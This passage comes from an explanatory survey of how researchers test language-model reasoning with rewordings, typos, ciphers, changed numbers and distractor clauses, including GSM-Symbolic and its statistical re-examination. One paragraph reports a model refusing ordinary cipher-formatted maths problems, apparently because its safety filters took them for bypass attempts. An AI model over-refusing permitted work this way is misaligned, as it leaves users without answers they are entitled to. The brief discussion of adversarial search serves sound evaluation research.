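# Adversarial and Counterfactual Testing of AI Reasoning: Methods, Findings and Limits

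## What brittle reasoning is and how a test can reveal it

Adversarial and counterfactual testing is a way to check how a language model arrives at its answers. A language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write replies. The tester changes a question in a controlled way, gives the model both versions and compares the replies. Some changes should affect the answer and others should not. The altered version is called "counterfactual" because it is the question as it would have been if one detail were different. Testing is "adversarial" when the tester chooses questions to try to make the model fail.

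Researchers mostly compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The score is the share of questions that a model gets right, and it doesn't show how the model reached its answers. The model may have worked the problems out, or it may have relied on a spurious cue, a feature of the input that often goes with the right answer but does not make it right. The questions, or close variants of them, may also have been in its training data, which researchers call contamination. Reasoning is brittle when it gives right answers on familiar inputs but fails after a change that it should be able to handle. Brittle and sound reasoning look the same on familiar inputs, and adversarial and counterfactual tests are meant to distinguish them.

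### Clever Hans

The standard historical example is Hans, a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, exhibited in Berlin in the early twentieth century. Hans appeared to add, read and keep track of the calendar, tapping out his answers with a hoof. Pfungst, who describes the investigation in *Clever Hans*, gave the horse the same kind of problem both when the questioner knew the answer and when nobody present did. This would make no difference to a horse that could calculate. When Hans had to tap the number on a card, he was right in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 trials when the questioner did not. For sums, von Osten whispered one number to the horse and Pfungst another, so that neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the two men knew the total.

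Hans was evidently getting the answers from the questioner somehow, and Pfungst investigated how by fitting the horse with large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of 56 trials when he could see the questioner, and in 2 of 35 when he could not. He wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort cannot explain the failures. Otherwise, discomfort would have been a confound, which is something other than the intended cue that the manipulation also changes and that could explain the result. In an earlier attempt with smaller blinders, nobody could say in 39 of 108 trials whether Hans had peered over the edge, and he was right in 72% of those. Counting them as blind trials, as von Osten did, would suggest that Hans did not need to see anybody.

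The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without knowing it when the tapping reached the number they expected. Pfungst then learned to give it deliberately. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4, kept still until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six such tests had similar results. This is better evidence than the blinders gave, because the cue now indicated a different number from the right answer, and the horse followed the cue.

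### Shortcuts in neural networks

The corresponding idea in machine learning is shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. Its toy example is a small neural network (a program that adjusts many numerical weights until its outputs fit the training examples) trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules fit these data: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position. The network learned to use position. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than chance once the experimenters broke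 the link between shape and position.

Testing on more pictures with the old arrangement would not have exposed this. Researchers usually split one collection of data at random, train on one part and test on the other, so any coincidence in the collection appears in both parts. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and this helped it predict pneumonia because hospitals differ in how common the disease is among their patients.

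The classic demonstration for language, *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), tested systems far weaker than today's on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A system can get this right by understanding the grammar, or by following a simpler rule of saying yes whenever every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. With this rule, it would also wrongly say yes when the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge". In MNLI, the large collection of sentence pairs used to train the four models, 2,158 examples supported the rule and only 261 contradicted it.

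All four models scored well on MNLI's own test. The researchers then built a new set, HANS, in which the rule gives the right answer for half the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. The models were almost always right on the first half but mostly scored under 10% on the second, where guessing would have given 50%. This gap is informative because a model that merely had trouble with unfamiliar sentences would have done badly on both halves. BERT, the strongest of the four, scored 0% on pairs that only swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

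Even a good benchmark score may not rule out the worst strategies, because models with nearly the same score can learn rather different things. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the starting weights of its last layer and the order of the examples. The 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test, but between 0% and 66% on the subject-object swaps.

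From such cases, Geirhos and colleagues conclude that researchers should not credit a system with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its performance equally well. They adapt this rule from one that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan proposed for animal behaviour, and add that networks may still be able to acquire such abilities. To show that a network has one, a test has to include cases where the ability and the shortcut lead to different answers.

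### The logic of an edit

A model f answers a question x with f(x), and the right answer is a(x). An edit T turns x into a new question T(x).

An answer-preserving edit is one for which a(T(x)) = a(x). The model should then satisfy

f(T(x)) = f(x).

An answer-changing edit, also called a counterfactual probe, is a small change for which a(T(x)) differs from a(x). The model should then satisfy

f(T(x)) = a(T(x)).

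A tester can check the first requirement without knowing the right answer, and so can apply it to thousands of questions that nobody has marked. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. They check whether two outputs are related in the right way, without knowing whether either is correct. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to language systems with a method named CheckList. Its *invariance test* makes a change that should not matter, such as swapping one place name for another in a tweet about an airline, and counts a failure when the predicted sentiment changes. Google's commercial sentiment service failed 20.8% of the time on place names, and Microsoft's failed 7.0% of the time. CheckList's *directional expectation test* makes a change with a known effect. After a tester adds "You are lame." to a tweet, for example, the predicted sentiment should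 not become more positive. Google's service failed such tests 34.6% of the time. The expected effect can be a direction, as here, or a particular new answer. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) applies the scheme to language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt.

A model can pass an invariance test by giving the same wrong answer before and after the edit. A program that prints the same word for every input would pass every such test, and only edits that change the correct answer would expose it. The two requirements are complementary because a very poor model can do well on either one alone.

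Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, state the invariance requirement more strictly. Let Z be whatever should not influence the answer, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been had Z taken the value z, with all else fixed. A model is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) for all values z and z'. Because a tester tries only some of these values, passing the tests cannot prove invariance, though a single failure disproves it. Somebody also has to choose Z. If a program that predicts film ratings changes its prediction when "Hugh Grant" replaces "Adam Sandler", it is probably using the genre, and Veitch and colleagues say that whether this counts as spurious depends on what the program is for. It is easier to agree on what should not affect the answer to an arithmetic problem, which may be one reason so many tests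 of reasoning use arithmetic.

### Mara's pears

A test could start with this problem: "Mara has 12 pears and buys 3 bags of 4 pears. How many pears does she have?" The answer is 12 + 3 × 4 = 24. Three edits, each made separately to the original problem, would expose different faults.

| Version | Right answer | Revealing wrong answer | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 | 19 | The model adds up every number it finds |
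| "Mara" becomes "Tomas" | 24 | Any other number | The model depends on the original wording, perhaps because it has memorised the problem |
| "The bags are green" added | 24 | 12 | The model takes the colour as a reason to leave some pears out |
| The bags hold plums | 12 | 24 | The model multiplies and adds whatever the question is about, or repeats the remembered answer |

The sentence about green bags is a distractor clause, an added statement meant not to affect the answer. Of the three edits, only the one about plums changes the answer, so a model that replies "24" to anything resembling this problem gets only that version wrong.

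Even this small test has two flaws. First, a model that answers 24 to the plum version may be following a template or recalling the original answer, and the test cannot distinguish the two. If Mara starts with 10 pears instead and the bags still hold plums, the template gives 22 and recall gives 24. The second flaw is worse. Three bags of four make 12, which is also the number of pears Mara started with, so a model that counts the plums and ignores the pears gets the right answer for the wrong reason. With bags of five, the right answer is still 12, but the mistaken count is 15.

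The plum version is counterfactual in the sense that the tester imagines a different purchase and writes it down as fact. The model sees only the new text. This differs from asking the model to reason about a hypothetical, as in "If Mara had bought plums instead of pears, how many pears would she have?" To answer that question, the model has to keep the actual purchase and the supposed one apart. A model whose arithmetic is sound could still get it wrong by mishandling the supposition.

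### Fixed edits and searched edits

Tests also differ in how the tester chooses the edits. The tester can choose them in advance and apply the same ones to every model, as in the pears example or in contrast sets, which are collections of small edits that change the answer. Or the tester can run an adversarial search, trying many inputs on a particular model and keeping those it fails on. Either method can produce both edits that keep the answer and edits that change it. Testers can also collect the inputs from a search into an adversarial test set, a fixed set of questions chosen because some model failed them.

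An early study shows that the difference has a large effect on scores. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, took questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and added a misleading sentence to the end of each paragraph. One question asked which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII. The paragraph named John Elway, and the added sentence said that quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV. The right answer was still Elway, but a leading system of the time switched to Dean.

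That system, an ensemble of BiDAF models, scored 80.0 on the original paragraphs using F1, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one. It scored 46.9 when the researchers added one sentence, picked at random from those that human checkers had approved. When they tried every approved sentence, up to five per question, and kept the one that lowered the score most, it scored 34.2. When they searched word by word for the most damaging string, without requiring it to be grammatical, it scored 2.7. The system was the same throughout, so the drop from 46.9 to 2.7 came from giving the search more freedom.

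Jia and Liang also tested people, whose score fell from 92.6 to 89.2 with one random added sentence and to 79.5 with the worst of several. They argue that much of the larger drop came from occasional random mistakes, which are more likely to be counted when only the worst of several attempts is kept. Someone who errs at random on 5% of questions will make at least one error in five attempts about 23% of the time. A score based on the worst of several edits therefore depends on both the number of tries and the harm the edits do. It shows that failures exist, but not how often a user would encounter them. Fixed edits are better for comparing models, though they may miss a particular model's weakness.

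Adversarial search overlaps with red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to find its faults before others do. In AI, red-teaming most often means trying to get past a model's safeguards, for instance to obtain dangerous instructions. Tests of reasoning borrow some of the techniques but look for wrong answers to legitimate questions.

### Measuring the result

*Accuracy drop* is the score on the original questions minus the score on the edited ones. If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, but only 80 after edits that leave the correct answers unchanged, the drop is 10 percentage points.

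*Flip rate* is the share of questions whose answer changes between two versions or two runs. In the same example, 14 answers might go from right to wrong, 4 from wrong to right and 2 from one wrong answer to another. The flip rate is then 20%, twice the drop, because gains offset losses in the drop. Gains and losses also largely cancelled among McCoy, Min and Linzen's copies of BERT, where two copies disagreed on 6.9% of the standard test's labels on average but never differed in accuracy by more than 1.2 points. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so some answers flip when the tester asks the same question again. If that happens on 8% of questions, a 20% flip rate after an edit is much weaker evidence of the edit's effect than it looks. When an edit changes the right answer, the tester wants the model's answer to flip, but only to the new right answer.

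The remaining two measures concern repeated attempts. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k do. For a task that a model solves on 80% of attempts,

pass@3 = 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992

pass^3 = 0.8³ = 0.512.

*τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k because a customer needs the agent to get it right every time. The paper considers pass@k better suited to work such as programming, where automatic checks can pick out the one good attempt. Pass^k is still used, for instance in *CAST* (2026), a study of training agents to use software tools.

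In practice nobody knows the true success rate, and plugging in the observed one gives a biased result. Take a model that succeeds half the time, so that its true pass^2 is 0.25. Over two attempts it will succeed never, once or twice with chances of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the average of the squared success rate is 0.375. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports the matching error for pass@k, which comes out too low. The remedy is to count combinations. With n attempts and c successes, the unbiased estimates for one task are

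pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n. Four successes in five attempts give an estimated pass^3 of 4/10 and a pass@3 of 1. The tester then averages over tasks, and the order matters: a model that always solves one task and solves another 60% of the time also averages 80%, but its pass^3 is 0.608, not 0.512.

*SEATauBench* (2026), which tests agents in Southeast Asian languages, measures consistency by dividing pass^3 by the single-attempt success rate, which gives 0.76 in the example above. A model that always solves half its tasks and never solves the other half would get a perfect 1, so the ratio has to be read alongside the success rate. Repeating a task also doesn't replace editing it, because in *τ-bench* the task stays the same across trials and only the wording of the conversation varies. A model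 that had memorised "24" as the answer to the problem about Mara's pears would have a perfect pass^k for any k, but would fail once the fruit was changed.

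## Rewording, typing errors and changed layout

The mildest answer-preserving edits change only the form of a question. "Mara has 12 pears" can be reworded as "There are 12 pears in Mara's basket", written with a typing error or put in a table, and the answer to the whole problem is still 24. Users vary their questions in these ways without meaning to.

### Paraphrase and layout

Small layout changes once had very large effects. Sclar and colleagues found in 2024 that format alone could move accuracy on a single task by up to 76 percentage points. The overview in *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) lists letter case, separators, spacing and the order of answer options among the changes that matter. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested the effect of wording by giving models multiple-choice questions in the original wording and in five paraphrases.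 Only a minority of the models consistently chose the same option.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) checked its paraphrases more strictly. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks, and the researchers discarded rewrites that shared 80% or more of their words with the original or failed either of two automatic checks of meaning. Average accuracy for the 13 models usually changed by no more than 5 points, but many individual answers changed. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, GPT-3.5's most common answer across the wordings differed from its answer to the original on 12.7% of questions. Scoring the most common answer instead of the original one raised its accuracy by 1.5 points.

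Faulty paraphrases may explain some of this instability. On GSM8K, average accuracy across the wordings fell by 3.3 to 6.4 points for all 13 models, weak and strong alike. GPT-4.1 lost 4.3 points on average, but only 0.4 when its most common answer across the wordings was scored. A few bad paraphrases would produce this pattern, since they would cause errors in every model but rarely change its most common answer. Human checkers agreed with the automatic verdicts on 92–98% of pairs, so a few faulty paraphrases could have passed.

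Faghih and colleagues report mismatch rates as high as just over 23%. That figure also needs careful interpretation, because on factual questions they count a move from a wrong answer to no answer as a change. GPT-3.5 changed category on 21.8% of the questions in SimpleQA, a factual benchmark. But it was right on only 9.1% in the original wording and 6.8% by majority, so at most 15.9% can have moved between right and wrong.

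In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) had a language model paraphrase 100 GSM8K problems, introduce spelling errors or change their format. She used automatic checks to reject versions that lost a number or changed the meaning. Because the model did not always make as large a change as she requested, she sorted the remaining versions into five severity levels by how much the text had actually changed. She measured this change as 1 − 2M/T, where M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the original and edited texts.

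| Model | Original problems | Paraphrased | Noisy spelling | Changed format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0% | 96.5% | 98.9% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 91.7% | 93.5% | 94.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.3% | 86.7% | 85.3% | 81.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | 72.3% | 68.5% | 47.2% | 73.2% |

The scores for edited problems give larger edits more weight. Golsefid also reports a "collapse point", the lowest level of editing at which a model's accuracy drops below 80% of its accuracy on the originals. No model reached it on paraphrases or changed formats, and only Phi-4-mini, a small model, reached it on noisy spelling. The threshold is lenient, because o4-mini could fall from 98% to 79% without collapsing. Her combined curve for all kinds of edit falls much further, to 65% for o4-mini at the highest level, but much of that drop comes from questions she deliberately made unanswerable.

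Rewording can apparently also raise accuracy. *Chain-of-Code Collapse* (Roh, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025), also known as "Break-The-Chain", tested nine models on 100 programming problems that Llama-3.1-8B had rewritten, for example as stories. It reports that the stories raised accuracy from 19% to 44.7% for Llama-3.1-8B itself and from 59% to 79.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder, but lowered it from 90% to 63% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

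Their breakdown by difficulty contradicts gains of this size. In it, Llama solves 45.5% of the easy stories, 4% of the medium ones and 29.4% of the hard ones. The scores on the original problems imply that 33 were easy, 50 medium and 17 hard, so Llama solved 22% of the stories overall. The same calculation gives 61% for Qwen2.5-Coder. Gains of two or three problems in 100, with one attempt at each, could easily be chance. Claude's loss becomes larger, with 41% of the stories solved. The largest gain that Roh and colleagues report, 35.3 points for Llama, followed changes to the worked examples in the problems. Calculated from the breakdown, it is 12 points.

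Some of the gains may also have come from clearer questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 11 problems only after the rewriting model added constraints meant to distract it. Roh and colleagues suggest that these constraints made unstated assumptions explicit. If so, the edits changed more than the wording.

### Typing errors

In the main tests of *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) misspelled 10% of the words, either by replacing a character with its neighbour on the keyboard or by swapping two adjacent characters. For comparison, they inserted fillers such as "um", which lengthen a question without misspelling anything. Qwen3.5-9B, one of four small open-weight (publicly downloadable) models tested, scored 84.5% on the original GSM8K questions, 70.6% with keyboard errors, 56.9% with swaps and 84.0% with fillers.

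Some of these edits changed the question. A swap can turn Mara's "12 pears" into "21 pears", which makes the right answer 33. A model that answers 33 is correct but is scored as wrong. Of 237 GSM8K answers that were right before the swaps, 77% became wrong when a swap hit a number and 33% when it did not. Zhu and colleagues describe their edits as preserving meaning but acknowledge that a corrupted number is still a valid number and that the text may contain no sign of the error. Golsefid's checks kept the numbers intact, which may be why o4-mini did so well on her noisy problems.

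The study includes a small comparison of GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning switched off and set to high. On clean text, average accuracy across four benchmarks was almost the same, at 90.8% without reasoning and 90.5% with it. Keyboard errors reduced accuracy to 81.5% without reasoning and 75.8% with reasoning, and swaps reduced it to 85.8% and 81.8%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the loss of accuracy worse, perhaps because the model carries an early misreading through more steps.

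This is weak evidence, because each benchmark contributed only 100 questions. On GSM8K with swapped characters, GPT-5.4 scored 82% without reasoning and 73% with it. If the two scores are treated as independent samples, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. The pattern also reversed on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, where keyboard errors lowered the score by 16 points without reasoning and 8 with it. In the same experiments, GPT-4o scored 42% on clean text and 50% with keyboard errors when it answered GSM8K questions directly, which is hard to explain except as noise.

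Zhu and colleagues also examined how the errors impair model performance. Language models process text as tokens, which are common words or pieces of words, and a misspelling can break a familiar word into several unusual pieces. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much weight a model gives each token when processing another. In the four open-weight models, these unusual pieces received a disproportionate share of attention, an effect the researchers call "attention diversion".

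To test whether the diverted attention caused the wrong answers, the researchers combined attention patterns and token contents from clean and misspelled versions of 100 GSM8K problems. The misspellings had lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 34 points. Restoring only the clean attention pattern lowered it further, by 41% of that drop. Restoring only the clean contents recovered 56% of the drop, and restoring both recovered 71%. The diverted attention therefore cannot fully explain the errors, and the model seems to need it to make some sense of the misspelled words. Once the researchers had accounted for damaged numbers, the amount of diverted attention did not predict which answers would be wrong.

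Their evidence that broken tokens, rather than added length, lower accuracy is also mixed. In a test on 500 problems, accuracy was 64.2% with keyboard errors and 66.2% with correctly spelled padding of the same length. Swapped characters broke up words just as much, but accuracy was 68.2%, higher than with the padding.

### Ciphers and grids

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, April 2026) goes much further in changing the form of problems. It applies 13 reversible transformations to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest for American school students.

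| Group | Transformations |
|---|---|
| Substituted words | "Not not" before numbers and adjectives; words redefined as their opposites; words wrapped in symbols |
| Two problems interleaved | Line by line; word by word; character by character |
| Reversed order | Sentences; words; the characters of each word |
| Text written into a grid | In a zigzag; around a rectangle; in rows of alternating direction; in columns of alternating direction |

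Reversing the characters of each word, for example, turns "Mara has 12 pears" into "araM sah 21 sraep". The researchers first cleaned up the text of every problem, including the versions they left untransformed. They then applied one transformation and confirmed with a program that they could recover the original. For every transformation except "not not", which needs no explanation, the prompt included the rule in plain English and an instruction to restore the problem before solving it. Three proprietary models each attempted every version 8 times, and five open-weight models each attempted every version 16 times. Replies were limited to about 32,000 tokens. The score was the share of replies with the right final answer.

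The strongest proprietary models were largely robust. GPT-5.4's score fell 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell 8%. Claude 4.6 Opus's score fell 52%, mostly because it refused prompts with rearranged characters. The open-weight models' scores fell by up to 54% on average, and some scored zero on individual transformations. All the models handled substituted words fairly well.

A refusal counts as a wrong answer in these scores, and so does a reply that reaches the token limit. If r is the share of refusals, t the share of replies cut off, d the share of the remaining replies that restore the problem correctly, and s the share of restored problems that the model solves, then

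score = (1 − r − t) × d × s,

assuming that a garbled problem never leads to the right answer. Suppose that s is 0.9. A model that refuses half the prompts and otherwise decodes perfectly scores 45%. So does a model that never refuses but decodes only half the prompts. Neither has become any worse at mathematics.

Claude's score is therefore a poor measure of its reasoning. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the ciphers as attempts to bypass its safeguards. Leaving refusals out of the score would not be fair either, because the refused prompts may have been harder. Reporting refusals, cut-off replies and wrong answers separately would be more useful. The distinction also matters to users, who can see a refusal but may not notice a wrong answer.

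Cut-off replies may explain much of Nemotron-7B's failure on text written around a rectangle. It scored zero and averaged 27,000 tokens per reply, so most of its replies could have reached the token limit. Qwen3-30B scored 1% on the column layout, but its replies averaged only 13,000 tokens. At most about 41% of them could have reached the limit, even if all the others were empty, so most of its failures had another cause.

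Decoding may well have been the cause. All 13 transformations preserve the answer, but most add work that differs between people and models. A person sees individual letters, whereas a model has to recover them from tokens. Golikov and colleagues call the decoding trivial for a person with pen and paper, though they did not test any people. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% with text in rows of alternating direction and 65% with text in columns. The mathematics was identical, and the column layout mainly makes the words harder to reassemble. This is better described as a test of decoding followed by mathematics than as a surface change. Scoring the restored text separately would show how much decoding and mathematics each contributed to the result.

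In one experiment without ciphers, the researchers gave the models several ordinary problems in a single prompt and scored only the last. All the open-weight models did worse than when they received that problem alone, which suggests that long earlier work can interfere with later reasoning. This result does not show that such interference caused the failures on the ciphers.

### How often answers change without an edit

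The baseline for a flip rate, which is how often answers change between runs of the unedited question, can be high even for an accurate model. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each question and its runs are independent. The chance that one of two runs is right and the other wrong is

2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

The model therefore gives different answers to 18% of questions even when the wording is unchanged, and the rate is slightly higher if two wrong answers can differ. A flip rate of 18% in a paraphrase test would not be evidence that rewording affects the model's answers.

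A tester cannot simply calculate this baseline from the accuracy, because questions differ in difficulty. If p is the chance of success on a particular question, the expected rate of change between right and wrong is the average of 2p(1 − p) over the questions, which equals

2 × [mean(p) × (1 − mean(p)) − variance(p)].

If a model is right 90% of the time on average, it can be expected to switch between right and wrong on at most 18% of questions when the same questions are run twice. If it always solves 80 questions out of 100 and solves the other 20 half the time, the expected rate is 10%. If it always solves 90 and never solves the other 10, the rate is zero. The tester has to run the original questions more than once to estimate the model's actual rate.

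*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two language models repeatedly choose the better of two responses to each of 29 questions. With nothing changed between runs, the verdict flipped about 14% of the time on average, but the rate reached 56% for one model on one reasoning question.

Few of the studies above measured this baseline.

| Study | How it handled variation between runs |
|---|---|
| Faghih and colleagues | Used deterministic settings |
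| Golsefid | Ran the original problems three times, but used only the average accuracy |
| Roh and colleagues | Scored the first solution to each problem |
| Zhu and colleagues | Used deterministic settings for the main tests, with three random draws of questions and errors |
| Golikov and colleagues | Took 8 or 16 answers per problem, but reported average accuracy and no flip rate |

Deterministic settings make a model always choose its most probable next token, which should remove the variation. But *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) cites several findings that repeated requests to hosted models can give different outputs even at settings that people expect to be deterministic. Random variation affects average accuracy less, because gains and losses tend to cancel, so the large drops in accuracy on the ciphers do not depend on a flip-rate baseline. It has more effect on results that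 start from questions the model first got right. In the 90% example, one in ten of those answers would be wrong on a second run anyway.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of edits with the variation between repeated runs. They tested two Llama models on 100 patient descriptions, taking ten answers to each version. The edits swapped or removed the patient's gender, or made the language more uncertain or more colourful. In 14 of 24 comparisons, the edit changed the answers more than repetition did. But 12 of those 14 effects were indistinguishable from the effect of a neutral paraphrase, matched as closely as possible for the share of text changed. The comparison with paraphrases used a different statistic and was more demanding, so the change of baseline may not account for the whole drop from 14 effects to two.

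Paraphrase is a useful second baseline for an edit with a particular target. In another experiment by Yang and colleagues, swapping the patient's gender flipped 14.9% of a model's answers to medical questions, but paraphrasing a single sentence flipped 14.1%, so the first figure is not by itself evidence of bias. The paraphrase should also change about as much text as the targeted edit, because the flip rate on one medical decision rose from 6% to 14% as they increased the share of tokens changed by paraphrasing from 5% to 60%.

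### Locating the fault

The flips that remain after a tester subtracts the baseline show that form affects the answers, but not that the reasoning failed. The model may have misread a word, solved a different question because the edit changed the meaning, failed to decode a grid or refused to try. Asking the model to restate the question plainly before solving it would help separate these cases. If the restatement is right but the solution is wrong, the fault is more likely in the reasoning, although the original wording may have contained a cue the model needed.

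A stable answer also does not show that the reasoning was sound, because a model can recall a memorised answer even when the form of the question changes. The AIME problems were public before the test, so a strong model could decode the cipher, recognise the problem and recall the answer. GPT-5.4's small loss is therefore good evidence that it can decode the cipher, but it does not rule out contamination. Testing for contamination requires changing the numbers in the problems.

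## New numbers and irrelevant clauses: GSM-Symbolic and its re-examination

Changing the numbers in a problem can reveal that a model has memorised it. If Mara starts with 15 pears and buys 4 bags of 6, the method is the same as before, but the answer is 39 and a remembered "24" is wrong. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) built a large test on this idea, and a second one that adds irrelevant clauses. They concluded that language models probably do not reason in any strict sense. Other researchers have disputed their statistics, their choice of numbers and the wording of their clauses.

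### Templates and variants

The researchers picked 100 problems at random from the GSM8K test set and turned each into a template that keeps the wording but replaces the names and numbers with variables. Each template gives its variables ranges and sets conditions that keep the answer sensible, such as requiring a division to leave no remainder. Mara's problem would become "[Name] has *a* pears and buys *b* bags of *c* pears", with the answer a + b × c. The researchers filled in each template 50 times and arranged the resulting 5,000 problems into 50 sets, each with one variant of every original. They checked ten variants of each template by hand and reviewed any question that fewer than two models answered correctly.

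GSM-Symbolic tested 25 models. Each model received eight worked examples before every question and wrote out its reasoning. The table gives the percentage of problems that each of five models solved. For the altered versions, this percentage is an average over the 50 sets.

| Model | 100 originals | New names and numbers | Two clauses added that change the answer | Distractor clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
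| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

New names and numbers made little difference to the strongest models but lowered the scores of many weaker ones by 4 to 12 points. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. The researchers suggested contamination as one explanation, since GSM8K had been public for years. Scores also varied across the 50 sets, by about 15 points from worst to best for Phi-3.5-mini, and the researchers argued that a pupil who understood the mathematics would not vary like this.

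### The distractor clauses

For the second test, GSM-NoOp, Mirzadeh and colleagues added to each template a statement that seems relevant but requires no operation. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and the much weaker Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. In another, Liam buys school supplies for a total of $291, and the added statement is that prices were 10% lower last year because of inflation. Asked what Liam should pay now, o1-preview subtracted 10% and answered $261.90.

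Every model did much worse on these problems. GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, and Phi-3-mini lost more than 65 points compared with its GSM8K score.

The researchers then tried to help the models by changing the eight worked examples. In one version, all eight were variants of the question without the distractor, so they showed the correct method. In another, the examples came from different NoOp problems, with solutions that ignored the extra clause. Neither version restored the accuracy of Llama3-8B or Phi-3, although some models with lower scores on ordinary problems improved considerably with the first.

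Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesize that current models cannot do genuine logical reasoning and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data. If so, a model that has seen many problems in which "smaller" or "discount" called for an operation would perform that operation whenever the word appeared. They conclude, a little more cautiously, that the models' reasoning "may be more akin to sophisticated pattern matching".

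### How much variation to expect

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models*, re-examined the published scores. They did not find the spread across the 50 sets surprising. If a model has the same chance p of solving each of N problems, and its successes are independent, the number it solves has variance

N × p × (1 − p).

For 100 problems and p = 0.8, the standard deviation is 4 problems, so gaps of several points between sets are normal. Phi-3-mini's scores had a standard deviation of 2.9 points, less than the 3.9 the formula predicts for a series of weighted coin tosses.

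The formula also explains why scores spread out more on harder problems, since p(1 − p) grows as p falls towards one half, however the model reaches its answers. Mirzadeh and colleagues had taken the wider spread as a sign that pattern matching was becoming more difficult.

The fall in accuracy on harder problems is less easy to dismiss. Ivanova and colleagues point out that each added step is another opportunity for an arithmetic slip. A model that gets 97% of steps right will get through three steps without error 91% of the time and five steps 86% of the time. But a constant rate of slips would not explain why Phi-3.5-mini's losses accelerated. Its score fell from 87.6% on the easiest version to 82.1%, 64.8% and 44.8% on successively harder ones. The added steps may have been harder than the original ones, since one of them was a 25% discount that applied only to bills over $10.

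To see whether the new names and numbers had lowered accuracy, Ivanova and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. Three models did significantly worse on the variants and one did significantly better. For the other 21, the difference could have been chance. When they pooled seven models from different families, they found weak evidence of a general decline, with a p-value of 0.047 for the largest models in the families and 0.078 for the smallest. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05.)

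The lack of a significant result for 21 models is weak evidence that they were unaffected. With only 100 original questions, a score of 85% has a standard error of 3.6 points, so a significance test would usually miss a real drop of 5 points. By contrast, all 25 models did significantly worse on NoOp, which adds distractor clauses, and the pooled p-value of 0.016 is the lowest that the test can give with seven models.

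### Comparing the same problems before and after

Ivanova and colleagues had only total scores, so they had to compare the originals with the variants as if they were unrelated problems. A tester with the individual answers can do better by pairing each problem with its edited version. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 originals and 85 of the edited versions, having lost 8 problems and gained 3. The 82 problems it solved both times and the 7 it failed both times carry no information about the direction of the change, which leaves 11. If the edit had no effect, each of those 11 would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss.

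The chance of 8 or more losses in 11 is

(165 + 55 + 11 + 1) / 2¹¹ = 232 / 2048 ≈ 0.113,

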